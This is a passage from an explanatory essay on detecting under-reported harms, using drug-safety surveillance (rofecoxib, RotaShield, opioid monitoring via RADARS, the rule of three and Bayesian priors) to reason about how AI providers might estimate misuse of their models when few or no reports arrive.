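μ − c + c × ln(c/μ)

They raise an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold fixed in advance. Suppose the threshold is 4. With 20 heart attacks expected and 30 observed, the result is 2.2 and surveillance continues. With 40 expected and 60 observed, the result is 4.3, which triggers the alarm. The excess is 50% in both cases, but chance is less likely to produce an excess that large when more heart attacks are expected.

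Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, tried this test on six years of old data from nine American health plans with about eight million members in total. They replayed the records as though the data were just arriving, to see when the test would have raised an alarm. The study included five pairs of a drug and a harm it was known to cause, one of which was rofecoxib and heart attacks. The test flagged four of the five, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and raised no false alarm for two pairs with no known link. Rofecoxib was on sale for about 64 months, so if its signal fell within that range and surveillance had started at launch, the alarm would have come at least two years before the drug was withdrawn.

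Researchers have since tried other records and methods:

| Records | Method | When rofecoxib gave a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Seven European databases covering 30 million people (Patadia and colleagues) | Heart attack rate on the drug compared with the rate off it | Third quarter of 2000 |
| UK general practices (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Each patient's drug use just before the event compared with the same patient's earlier use | 2 years after launch |
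| UK general practices (Moslemzadeh and colleagues) | Patients who had an event compared with similar patients who had not | 3 years after launch |

The earliest signals may be less reliable than later ones. Patadia and colleagues first found a relative risk of 4.5, which later settled at about 2, and their method did not correct for differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't. Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a ratio of 3.94 after two years by comparing patients with themselves at different times. Rofecoxib was new then, and they acknowledge that this method exaggerates the risk of a drug whose use is growing, because patients are more likely to be taking it later than earlier.

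All these researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. A real system in 1999 would have had to monitor many drugs for many harms, with more chances of false alarms. It would also have had to wait for the data, which Patadia and colleagues think could have added six months to a year.

Drazen doubts that records can settle such a question, because people who take a drug differ from people who don't in ways that affect their hearts. He thinks only a randomised trial designed to look for the risk could establish its size. That is a good reason not to treat an alarm from records as proof, but such an alarm could have shown that a trial was urgent. It might also have weakened the claim that naproxen explained the VIGOR result. It would not have guaranteed action, since rofecoxib stayed on the market for four years after the warning from VIGOR.

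### Sentinel and its limits

In 2008 the FDA created Sentinel, a national system for active surveillance. Insurers and other health organisations keep their own records and run the agency's queries on them, so the FDA does not need to gather the data in one place. By 2016 the network held medical and pharmacy data on 178 million members, over twenty times as many as in the test by Brown and colleagues.

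A system this large can detect a fairly small increase in a common harm, but only if someone thinks to look for it. The Scientist's *How Safe Is Your Medicine Cabinet* reported that the FDA had used the pilot version, which then covered 110 million people, only to follow up suspected harms. The agency has since added methods that search for unexpected harms, but searching across thousands of diagnoses produces more false leads than checking one.

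Insurance records are incomplete. They cover the prescriptions that insurers pay for, so they generally omit painkillers bought without a prescription. They omit mild reactions that never lead to a medical visit. People also change insurers, which makes harms that take years to develop harder to follow.

### A harm that voluntary reports did catch

Passive reporting worked much better for RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The FDA approved it in August 1998. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Twelve of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. That month, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors suspend use of the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies estimated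 the risk at roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

Intussusception is rare. It affected about one in 2,000 US infants each year at that time. It usually sends the child to hospital, and a parent or doctor can easily remember a vaccination from the previous week. Doctors also had some warning, because a few cases had occurred in the trials and the vaccine's label listed the condition as a possible reaction.

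Even so, the number of reports did not prove that the vaccine was responsible. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and the CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose. If doctors had reported every case, the 15 reports would be no more than expected from a harmless vaccine. Investigators still had a reason to look, because doctors do not report every case and most of the reported cases had followed the first dose. To confirm the risk, they needed studies with a defined population and a comparison group.

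### From the first report to withdrawal

RotaShield left the market unusually fast, about 14 months after its approval. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched for every medicine that a company or regulator had withdrawn because of harm to patients. The median gap between the first published report of the reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. Drugs whose harms were reported sooner after launch were not withdrawn any faster after the report.

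Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a single case report seldom justifies withdrawing a useful medicine, and regulators may reasonably try a warning first. But a provider or regulator can still take years to act on a correct report.

In 71% of the withdrawals, case reports were the best evidence available. But the review could include only drugs whose harms somebody had recognised, so this figure does not show that regulators can rely on reports. If a drug slightly increased the number of heart attacks and nobody tested for this, it would still be on sale and missing from the list. The share has also fallen, from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched since 2000, though the recent group contains only 26 drugs.

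### Common harms and rare ones

Drazen likewise argues from the rofecoxib case that voluntary reports can reveal an increase in rare events, such as sudden liver failure, but that an increase in common events, such as heart attacks or strokes, is much harder to detect. Common harms also matter more to public health, because even a small relative increase affects many people.

An invented example shows how much the background rate matters. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and doctors report 5% of all cases of a harm, whether or not the drug caused them:

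| Harm | Cases without the drug | Extra cases from the drug | Expected reports without the extra cases | Expected reports with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1 | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Common | 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 505 |
| Common | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 550 |

If doctors report 5% of cases, 100 extra cases produce five reports. Those five would attract attention if doctors almost never saw the harm. For a common harm that already produces 500 reports, they would be hard to notice, because that number could easily vary by 20 or more by chance. Even 1,000 extra cases would be hard to recognise, because doctors reporting 5.5% of cases instead of 5% would produce the same increase. The example also overstates how well passive reporting detects common harms, since it assumes the same reporting rate for both kinds of harm. Doctors are less likely to report a heart attack than a strange illness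 that began the day after an injection.

Passive reporting therefore works best for harms that are rare, striking and easy to connect to their cause, and tends to miss increases in common ones. Much AI misuse probably adds to common harms. Phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, were widespread long before chatbots, and one written by a model looks like any other. If a model helped criminals send 10% more of them, banks might notice more fraud without connecting it to the model. The provider would be more likely to hear about a bizarre crime in which police found the chatbot conversation on the suspect's phone, even if phishing did far more damage in total.

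## Opioid painkillers: when the people who misuse a product hide it

People who misuse opioid painkillers such as oxycodone often hide it, because a doctor who finds out may stop prescribing, and buying the pills on the street is a crime. Patients who took rofecoxib had no reason to hide a heart attack. The FDA uses "misuse" for taking an opioid for pain but not as directed, and "abuse" for taking it for a psychological effect such as a high. In everyday speech, "misuse" covers both.

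### The 1980 letter

In January 1980 the New England Journal of Medicine printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, who worked for a drug surveillance programme in Boston. They had examined the files of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. Among those 11,882, they found four cases of "reasonably well documented" addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no history of addiction.

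Porter and Jick counted only cases recorded in the hospital files. To be among the four, a patient had to become addicted during the stay, and someone had to notice and write it down. A patient who went home with a prescription and became addicted two months later would not be counted, nor would one who hid the problem from the nurses. The letter gave no doses, no length of treatment and no definition of addiction. Its finding may well be right for short hospital treatment, but it has no bearing on people who take opioids for months or years to treat a bad back.

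Many later articles overstated what Porter and Jick's 1980 letter had shown. *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) found 608 articles that had cited the letter by March 2017. Of these, 439 (72%) cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and only 117 (19%) mentioned that the letter's patients had been in hospital. Eleven other letters published in the journal around the same time had a median of 11 citations each. Citations of Porter and Jick increased markedly after OxyContin, a long-acting form of oxycodone, went on sale in 1995. One of the citing articles, quoted by CBS News, described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

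Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter had a profound effect on its own. The citations show that hundreds of authors repeated the letter's narrow count without the condition that made it true, but they can't settle this disagreement because they don't show what doctors read or why they prescribed.

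Researchers eventually interviewed long-term patients to look for addiction. In a study that the FDA had ordered, they followed two groups of 978 and 1,244 patients who had recently started long-term opioid treatment (FDA, 2025). Within 12 months, about 22% had begun to misuse their opioids, about 9% had begun to abuse them, and between 1% and 6% had become addicted.

Even 1% is about 30 times the rate in the 1980 letter. The gap doesn't show how many cases the hospital files missed, because the later patients took opioids for much longer and the researchers defined addiction differently. The newer figures could also be too low. Patients counted as misusing opioids only if they admitted it, and the study left out anyone who had missed too many follow-up assessments, which people with a serious drug problem may be more likely to do.

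### Several partial sources

Insurance records are of little use for tracking opioid misuse, though they could reveal rofecoxib's heart attacks. People often take opioids prescribed for someone else, so prescription records do not show who took them, and billing codes seldom record misuse. The FDA's *Data and Methods for Evaluating the Impact of Opioid Formulations* (2017) describes the sources researchers use instead. Several belong to RADARS (Researched Abuse, Diversion and Addiction-Related Surveillance), a US system that drug companies and regulators use to track misuse of particular products.

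| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | Calls for help from people who took a drug, their carers or health workers, often with the product's name | Misuse that leads to no call; people who die quickly and alone |
| Treatment programmes | Anonymous questionnaires about drugs that new patients used "to get high" in the past 30 days | People who never enter treatment; brands that patients confuse |
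| Police diversion reports | Cases in which about 300 investigators found prescription drugs outside legal channels | Drugs and places that the police give low priority |
| Street prices | Prices that anonymous visitors enter on a website | Any proof that the sale took place, or that the buyer misused the drug |
| Surveys | Answers from people who may never have met a doctor or police officer about their drug use | People who lie or decline; in the main household survey, prisoners and homeless people outside shelters |

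Most of these sources cover people when they have less reason or ability to hide their misuse. When someone overdoses, the caller has to name the drug to get help. Patients in treatment have already admitted to a problem, and the questionnaire is anonymous. The police don't need the user's cooperation.

Each source also has its own reporting probability s, which can change for reasons unrelated to misuse. If courts send more offenders to treatment, more people will fill in the questionnaires. Clinics join and leave the RADARS network, so the answers may change because different towns are taking part. A police force that receives money for a drug squad will find more diverted pills.

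The FDA thinks that a small but unknown fraction of overdoses and other abuse leads to a call to a poison centre. Deaths that happen quickly and alone are unlikely to lead to a call, so the centres may miss the most cases for the deadliest drugs. In principle, a drug that kills faster could therefore appear safer in their data.

In its *Response to Docket No. FDA-2017-N-2903* (2017), the RADARS System accepts that callers under-report, but argues that the trend is still informative if they report about the same share of cases over time. Some people had suspected that this share was falling, because poison centres were receiving fewer calls. RADARS replied that most of the decline was in requests for information, such as how to identify a pill, which people could now look up online. Calls about adults who had taken a pharmaceutical product stayed stable from 2009 to 2015.

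This is reasonable evidence against a general decline in the use of poison centres. It is weaker evidence about opioids, because the total could stay stable if calls about opioid abuse fell while calls about other drugs rose. RADARS acknowledges that nobody had published an in-depth study of why people call.

The number of misuse reports also depends on how widely a product is prescribed. *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* followed Xtampza ER, a long-acting oxycodone product, through five RADARS programmes. Xtampza ER had about 604,000 prescriptions in its first three years, while OxyContin had 7.67 million over the same period. If people misused both at the same rate per prescription and reported it equally often, OxyContin would have nearly 13 times as many reports.

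### Why agreement between sources counts for more

Suppose calls to poison centres about a drug fall by half. The calls alone cannot show whether misuse halved or people became half as likely to call. If treatment questionnaires and police reports also show a fall of about half, a drop in misuse would explain all three declines. If misuse did not drop, the chance of it being reported must have halved in all three sources at about the same time.

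As an invented example, suppose each source has a 20% chance of showing such a fall when misuse has not changed. If the sources are independent, the chance that all three show it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if a single cause produces the fall in all three, the chance stays at 20%, and the second and third sources add no evidence.

Real sources fall somewhere in between. Publicity about a drug might prompt more calls to poison centres, more admissions to treatment and more police work in the same month. One overdose may also appear in both poison-centre data and a count of emergency visits, because health workers call poison centres about patients they are treating.

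RADARS has compared its poison-centre data with outside records of emergency visits and deaths. For seven opioids, the R² between the rate of calls and the rate of emergency visits in the Drug Abuse Warning Network, a federal system, ranged from 0.84 to 0.99. R² is the share of the variation in one series that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for. *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* (Dasgupta, Davis and colleagues, 2012) found an R² of 0.77 between calls about methadone and deaths from it. The people in the calls were younger than those who died and more often female, so the two sources were not simply recording the same cases.

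These are strong correlations, but two series that both rise for several years will correlate even if they are largely unrelated. Richard Dart, the head of RADARS, co-authored both comparisons. A correlation also doesn't show how many cases a source misses. If 2% of overdoses led to a call every year, calls would correlate perfectly with overdoses, even though 98% of overdoses led to no call. Agreement between sources is therefore better evidence about whether misuse is rising or falling than about how much there is.

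### When the manufacturer runs the count

Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, set up RADARS in 2001, when regulators were worried about misuse of the drug. The company stood to gain from low numbers. In 2007 Purdue and three of its executives pleaded guilty to federal charges that they had misled regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

A company can make its product look better without falsifying anything by choosing what to divide the number of abuse cases by. Suppose drug A has a million prescriptions and 500 known cases of abuse, and drug B has 50,000 prescriptions and 50 cases. B has twice as many cases per prescription, but A has ten times as many per head of population. Both calculations are legitimate, and RADARS says that no single denominator may be ideal for every analysis. The maker of A would prefer the rate per prescription, and the maker of B would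 prefer the rate per head. A company that owns the data can also decide which results to publish.

In January 2006 Purdue and Denver Health, a public hospital system in Colorado, announced that Denver Health had acquired RADARS. Purdue remained a paying subscriber. Dart (2013), in *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drug Abuse*, told a meeting that subscriptions from several drug companies funded the system, but that Denver Health owned all the data and restricted how subscribers could use them. *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics* states that each RADARS programme has its own independent investigator and that subscribers had no part in the study's analysis.

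Critics consider RADARS's independence incomplete. Awesome Capital's *Groups Blast FDA's Opioid Abuse Surveillance Proposal* (2024), a reprint of a MedPage Today article, describes objections from several advocacy groups. One, Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing (PROP), wrote that the Sackler family, which owned Purdue, had appointed the original advisory board and that five of its members were still on the eight-person board. PROP also alleged that Purdue paid RADARS for consulting, lobbying and advocacy until at least 2018. Much of this came from a lawsuit by Colorado's attorney general that was still unresolved. RADARS replied that it only provides data, on the same terms to every subscriber, and does not promote drugs.

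The payments are better documented, though Denver Health disputes some of them. Axios' *The opioid tracking group with Big Pharma ties* (2019) reported that RADARS and its affiliated poison centre brought in more than $25 million in 2018, mostly from subscriptions. It also reported that Purdue paid Dart more than $112,000 for consulting in 2014, one of the disputed payments. The consumer group Public Citizen, in its *Comment regarding the FDA's proposed funding of the RADARS drug abuse surveillance*, found that two doctors on the advisory board had each received over $580,000 from the drug industry in seven years.

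None of this shows that any RADARS figure is wrong. Subscribers cannot order Denver Health to change a number, but it would lose a lot of money if the opioid makers cancelled their subscriptions. The makers also benefit from low numbers. Axios reported that when Oklahoma sued Johnson & Johnson over opioids, the company cited RADARS in court to show that people did not often abuse its products. Such data could show that one drug had fewer known cases than another, but not that abuse was rare, since most cases never reach a poison centre or a clinic.

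The best defence of Purdue's role is that nobody else was doing the work. In 2003 Congress's audit office, the GAO, could not determine whether OxyContin's wide availability had contributed to its misuse, because the data on abuse and diversion were "not reliable, comprehensive, or timely", according to its report *Prescription Drugs*. *Purdue Pharma L.P. And Denver Health Announce Agreement On National Surveillance System* called RADARS the first national effort to study both abuse and diversion of specific opioids. Purdue and Denver Health had an interest in making that claim, but the GAO had no such interest when it reported that the existing data were poor. Purdue had the money, and pressure from regulators gave it a motive. If everyone had waited for an independent body, data collection would probably have started years later.

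That justifies letting a manufacturer start the surveillance but not keep control of it. PROP wanted the FDA to rely on a better-funded Drug Abuse Warning Network or to invite bids from researchers without conflicts of interest. But emergency-room data often do not identify the product. According to Pink Sheet's *Will US FDA Change Its Conflict Of Interest Policies*, the FDA defended its use of RADARS on similar grounds, saying federal databases lack the necessary information on opioid misuse.

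The plan the critics objected to included a test of RADARS itself. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2023), the FDA proposed to pay for a study of whether people understood the treatment questionnaire and gave the same answers when asked again. It dropped the study in January 2025, citing "circumstances and timing" in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection* (2025). The study would have been useful to the critics too, although they had good reason to ask who would carry it out.

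The study of long-term patients is a better example to follow. A consortium of opioid manufacturers ran it because the FDA required it. The researchers set their methods in advance, the FDA reviewed those methods, and outside scientists could discuss them at a public workshop. The manufacturers presumably did not want to learn that 22% of these patients began misusing their drugs within a year, but the FDA published the figure and ordered the companies to describe the results on their labels. This is some evidence that companies can credibly measure misuse of their own products if a regulator decides what they must study and they cannot suppress the results.

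### How far the parallel with AI goes

Like opioid misuse, AI misuse can be deliberate and concealed. Someone who uses a chatbot for fraud may disguise the purpose of a request, much as a patient may exaggerate pain to get a prescription. A provider that counts only the cases its staff have documented may miss others, as Porter and Jick may have when they relied on hospital files. People may also drop the qualifications when they repeat a provider's statements. OpenAI said it had *seen* no strong evidence of GPT-2 misuse, which someone could easily shorten to "GPT-2 was not misused".

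AI providers also have a commercial interest in low numbers, because a high misuse rate could bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. They can choose a denominator that makes misuse look rare. Misuse per million conversations will fall if millions of new users arrive to ask for recipes, even if the number of frauds stays the same. A provider may still want to publicise the misuse it catches as proof that its monitoring works, but that gives it no reason to publish an estimate of what it missed.

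The largest difference is that an AI provider with logs can search the conversations, as Anthropic does with its model Claude. The developer of an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own computers, cannot do this, so its position is closer to a drug company's.

AI misuse is harder to track in another respect. Opioid misuse often injures the person who does it, who may then need a poison centre, a hospital or a treatment programme. Someone who uses AI for fraud harms other people and never has to ask for help, so there is no real equivalent of the poison centre and treatment programme data that are among the most useful RADARS sources. The victims may come forward, but they have no test that can show AI was used, whereas a blood test can often identify an opioid.

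AI misuse may also be much more concentrated among a few people than opioid misuse is. One person can take only so many pills, but one person with an automated script could send a model thousands of harmful requests a day. Although an anonymous survey might give a fair estimate of how many people misuse opioids, a similar survey about AI could easily miss the few people responsible for most of the harm.

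A provider could still build a rough equivalent of RADARS from police files, banks' fraud investigations, discussions on criminal forums, the black-market price of stolen accounts and anonymous surveys. None of these would give it a misuse rate. But if its own count of misuse fell while several of these indicators rose, it would have reason to suspect that its monitoring had got worse or that the misuse had moved to another company's model.

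## A surgeon with no complications: what zero events can prove

A provider with no reports of misuse can still calculate how much misuse could have happened without its knowledge. It has no count to correct for under-reporting and no trend to compare with other sources, but it can use a method that doctors apply to treatments that have not yet caused complications.

In the 1990s, surgeons were rapidly taking up endoscopic operations, which they perform through small openings using a camera. Some claimed that no patient in their series had died, or even that none had suffered a complication. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them that surgeons do sometimes cut a bile duct by mistake, just as aeroplanes sometimes crash. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations may be very good or may have been lucky.

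People outside medicine make the same claim. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a Canadian broadcast in which someone called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

### The rule of three

Suppose every operation has the same probability p of a complication. One operation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n operations all go well with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a clean record would be very unlikely. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually look for the value at which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

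(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so n × p is about 3 and:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n operations has a complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a complication, the risk per operation could still be as high as 3%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for more than 30 operations. At 30, it gives 10%, which is already close to the exact answer of 9.5%.

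The rule became widely known through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" "The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems" (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) repeats some of its examples, including a surgeon with a perfect record so far and an airline that has never had a fatality.

The rule depends on several assumptions:

- Every operation carries the same risk, and future patients resemble past ones.
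- The operations are independent, so a complication in one does not make another more likely.
- Someone would have noticed and recorded any complication.
- Nobody picked the series because it was clean. A surgeon who starts counting the day after a complication will have a good record for a while.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. If 20 surgeons each do 100 operations with a 3% risk of complications per operation, about one of them will have no complications by luck. If only that surgeon publishes, readers will see a perfect record from someone no better than the other 19. The same could happen if many AI companies release models and only those with no reports of misuse say so.

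Even when all the assumptions hold, the limit can be too high to be useful. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives the example of a drug tested on 6,000 patients for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, with no cases of liver failure. The rule gives an upper limit of one case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 a year, the trials can only rule out that the drug makes it more than 100 times as common.

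### When some events go unreported

The rule of three counts an unreported complication as one that did not happen. For AI misuse, the calculation needs the reporting probability s. Suppose each user misuses a model with probability p, and the provider hears about each misuser with probability s. It then receives a report about any given user with probability p × s, and the chance of no reports about n users is (1 − ps)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and following the same steps gives p × s ≈ 3/n, so:

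p ≈ 3/(n × s)

Suppose a model has one million users and the provider has received no reports. The upper limit on the number of misusers depends heavily on s:

| Reporting probability s | Upper limit on misusers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.06 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 |

The 0.06 is the median estimate for voluntary reports of drug reactions. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.18, which would put the limit anywhere from 150 to 17 misusers. A provider unsure of s should therefore calculate the limit from the lowest value it finds credible. If n × s is less than 3, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the absence of reports doesn't rule out any level of misuse. A provider with 1,000 customers and an s of 0.001 would have a 37% chance of receiving no reports even if every customer misused the model.

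European drug regulators build this distinction into their rules. A 2009 European Commission guideline covers reactions that doctors have reported since a drug's launch but that never appeared in a trial. To state the frequency of such a reaction, a company may use 3/X, where X is the number of people in all the studies that could have detected it, for example because they followed patients for long enough. If none of 3,600 people had the reaction, the upper limit is 1 in 1,200, and the company must label the reaction "rare". It may not calculate the frequency from the rate of voluntary reports. The guideline also bars companies from claiming that a drug is "well tolerated" or that a particular reaction does not occur.

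*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the Commission's method may assign an unobserved reaction a higher frequency than the true one, because small trials give a high upper limit however rare the reaction is. That is a real drawback, but a doctor who reads the label won't mistake a lack of reports for a low risk. Under a similar rule, an AI provider could not cite a lack of complaints as evidence that misuse was rare.

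### Asking compared with waiting

A study of fluoride varnish, which protects children's teeth from decay, shows how much it matters to look for adverse events. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* (Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues, 2017) combined three trials in which 2,424 children received 10,249 treatments. After each treatment, staff tried to contact a parent, usually by phone, to ask whether the child had been ill. They reached one after 8,548 treatments. Parents described nine illnesses or injuries that led to a medical visit, including pneumonia and frostbite, but the investigators attributed none of them to the varnish.

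The researchers' lowest upper limit was 0.035%, which is 3 divided by 8,548. The denominator rightly excludes about 1,700 treatments after which nobody reached a parent, because a child cannot be counted as having had no reaction if nobody asked.

Garcia and colleagues contrast their trials with a North Carolina programme in which doctors treated more than 250,000 children and nobody reported a reaction. If doctors had been certain to report every reaction, the rule of three would give a limit of 0.0012%, about 30 times lower than the trials' figure. But the programme relied on doctors taking the time to report. Assuming one treatment per child, it gives a lower limit than the trials' phone calls only if doctors would have reported more than about 3.4% of reactions. Their reporting rate may well have been higher than that, but without an estimate of it, the trials' 8,548 contacts are better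 evidence than the programme's 250,000 children.

The phone calls were not perfect either. Six months after her child's last treatment, one parent said the last two treatments had caused blisters on the tongue and difficulty swallowing, though she had not mentioned any problem when staff called. The case did not meet the trial's definition of an adverse event, so the count stayed at zero, but the investigator reported it to the FDA. Ten parents also said at other times that their child was allergic to the varnish, and six of them later said the opposite. An AI provider that surveyed its customers would probably get similarly inconsistent answers, and customers who had misused the model would have a reason to lie.

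*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking of any study that found no harm how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. AI providers often publish the number of users or conversations, but they would also need to say how likely they were to hear about misuse.

### Why reports alone cannot reveal s

If one million users produce no reports of misuse, then the share of users who misuse the model (p) multiplied by the chance that their misuse is reported (s) is at most about three in a million. When s is unknown, the absence of reports doesn't limit p on its own.

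Even when some reports exist, they may not show how many cases went unreported. *A marginal moment matching approach for fitting endemic-epidemic models* (2020) examined weekly counts of infectious disease and found that models with different reporting probabilities could fit the same data almost equally well. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) likewise concludes that researchers need extra information, such as some counts they know to be complete.

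Duplicate reports are a partial exception. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied reports that New Yorkers made to the city about problems with street trees. They proved that the data could not separate the number of incidents from people's readiness to report them if researchers threw away the duplicates. With duplicates, the first report shows that a tree has fallen, for example, and later reports show how readily people report it:

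reporting rate = further reports ÷ time between the first report and the inspection

Both quantities are totals over all incidents, and the researchers stopped tracking an incident after a fixed period if no inspector had come. They found that downtown Manhattan residents reported comparable problems at three times the rate of Queens residents. A city that sent its crews wherever the most reports came from would neglect Queens.

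An AI provider might apply the same idea to fraud campaigns with many victims. Suppose it learns of 100 campaigns, of which 90 led to one complaint, nine to two and one to three. If complaints arrive independently and every campaign is equally likely to attract them, this pattern implies an average of 0.2 complaints per campaign. About 82% of campaigns would then lead to no complaints, so there would be about 550 in total. The true number could be much higher, because some campaigns may be so well hidden that no victim connects them to a model. The method also depends on repeat complaints about the same campaign, so a provider with no reports can't use it.

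### Misuse that comes in clusters

The rule of three also assumes independent events. In the fluoride trials, the average child had 4.2 treatments. A child allergic to the varnish might react every time, so treating one child four times provides less information than treating four children once each.

Garcia and colleagues allowed for this with a number called the intracluster correlation. It is 0 if a child's reaction to one treatment has no bearing on the next, and 1 if a child either always reacts or never does. With m treatments per child, the upper limit increases by this factor:

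1 + (m − 1) × correlation

The limit rises from 0.035% to 0.092% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.148% at a correlation of 1. The researchers gave all three figures because they had found no reactions and so could not estimate the correlation.

For AI misuse, the factor could be far larger, because one group can run many accounts. Suppose misuse comes from groups with 1,000 accounts each, and the provider discovers either a whole group or none of it. One million accounts then contain 1,000 independent units. Even if the provider would hear about every group that misuses the model, the upper limit is three groups, or 3,000 accounts, instead of three accounts. If s is 0.06, the limit rises to 50 groups, or 50,000 accounts in total.

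But clusters can also make misuse easier to discover. In the fraud example, each of 1,000 separate events had a 0.18% chance of being reported, so the chance of at least one report was about five in six. A clumsy campaign that reaches thousands of people is therefore likely to come to the provider's attention eventually, though a careful group may reach just as many without being reported.

### Is the rule too pessimistic?

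Some statisticians object that the rule of three makes a clean record look worse than it is. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, call three standard approaches to zero events "unduly pessimistic". Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, explain that a worst case is a poor basis for comparing two treatments, and that combining several worst cases gives a result far more pessimistic than any of them. They suggest estimating the risk as 2/(5n) when no events have occurred.

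In one of their examples, a national audit finds that one in 100 sepsis deaths was preventable. A hospital changes how it manages sepsis and then has no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 6%, so it can't show an improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, which they treat as a reduction from the national 1%.

That conclusion is too strong. If the hospital's risk had stayed at 1%, it would still have had a 61% chance of no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The formula would show an improvement after only 41 patients without a preventable death, and about two-thirds of hospitals that had changed nothing would reach 41.

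Quigley and colleagues are right that an upper limit is not an estimate. A provider with one million users, no reports and an s of 0.06 should not claim that it probably has 50 misusers. But replacing the limit with 2/(5n) and dividing by s would give about seven misusers, which looks like a measurement but comes only from a formula and a guess about s.

Winkler and colleagues' better remedy is to start from what is already known. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make X-ray images clearer, and the standard agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of them. A new agent causes none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times that of the old agent, although nobody had particular reason to expect the new one to be so dangerous.

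In Bayesian statistics, a researcher describes existing beliefs as a probability distribution, called the prior, and updates it with the data. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the average fell to 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.11%.

A supposedly neutral prior does not avoid this choice, because several are in common use. With zero events in 167 patients, the upper limit that the risk has a 95% chance of being below can be anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on which prior the researcher picks.

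Their own estimate also depends on the prior. At the old agent's risk, a radiologist would expect only 0.25 reactions among 167 patients, so seeing none is not surprising. The estimate falls to a seventh of its starting value because the prior is weak, equivalent to information from 28 patients. A prior with the same average but equivalent to information from 5,000 patients would lower the estimate only from 0.15% to about 0.145%. Nobody has a well-studied older product to compare with when estimating AI misuse, so a provider should show how its conclusion changes under several reasonable priors.

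Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. Hers was the screening programme's first positive result, after about 13,000 correct negatives. To judge how worried to be, her father needed the test's false-positive rate. The rule of three gave an upper limit of 0.023%, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. The paper's best estimate was one in 14,000, or about 0.007%, which implied a 5.3% chance. The supposedly cautious upper limit made the disorder seem less likely, because a positive result is more likely to be false when the false-positive rate is higher.

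A provider could make the same mistake with its monitor. If it assumes the highest plausible false-positive rate, it will think more flagged conversations are harmless and underestimate misuse.

### How much silence counts

Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the common saying. If a report would make a provider think misuse more likely, then the lack of one should make the provider think misuse at least slightly less likely. The philosopher Elliott Sober made this argument in 2009 using fossils. Finding an intermediate form between two species supports the view that they share an ancestor, so searching and failing to find one is some evidence against it. But that evidence can be extremely weak, because few animals leave fossils.

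The same reasoning shows how much weight to give an absence of reports. Suppose a provider thinks it equally likely that there is no misuse or that there is enough to produce ten events on average. If the events are independent and each is reported with probability s, the chance of no reports in the second case is e^(−10s).

| s | Chance of no reports if there is misuse | Probability of misuse after no reports |
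|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.06 | 0.55 | 35% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
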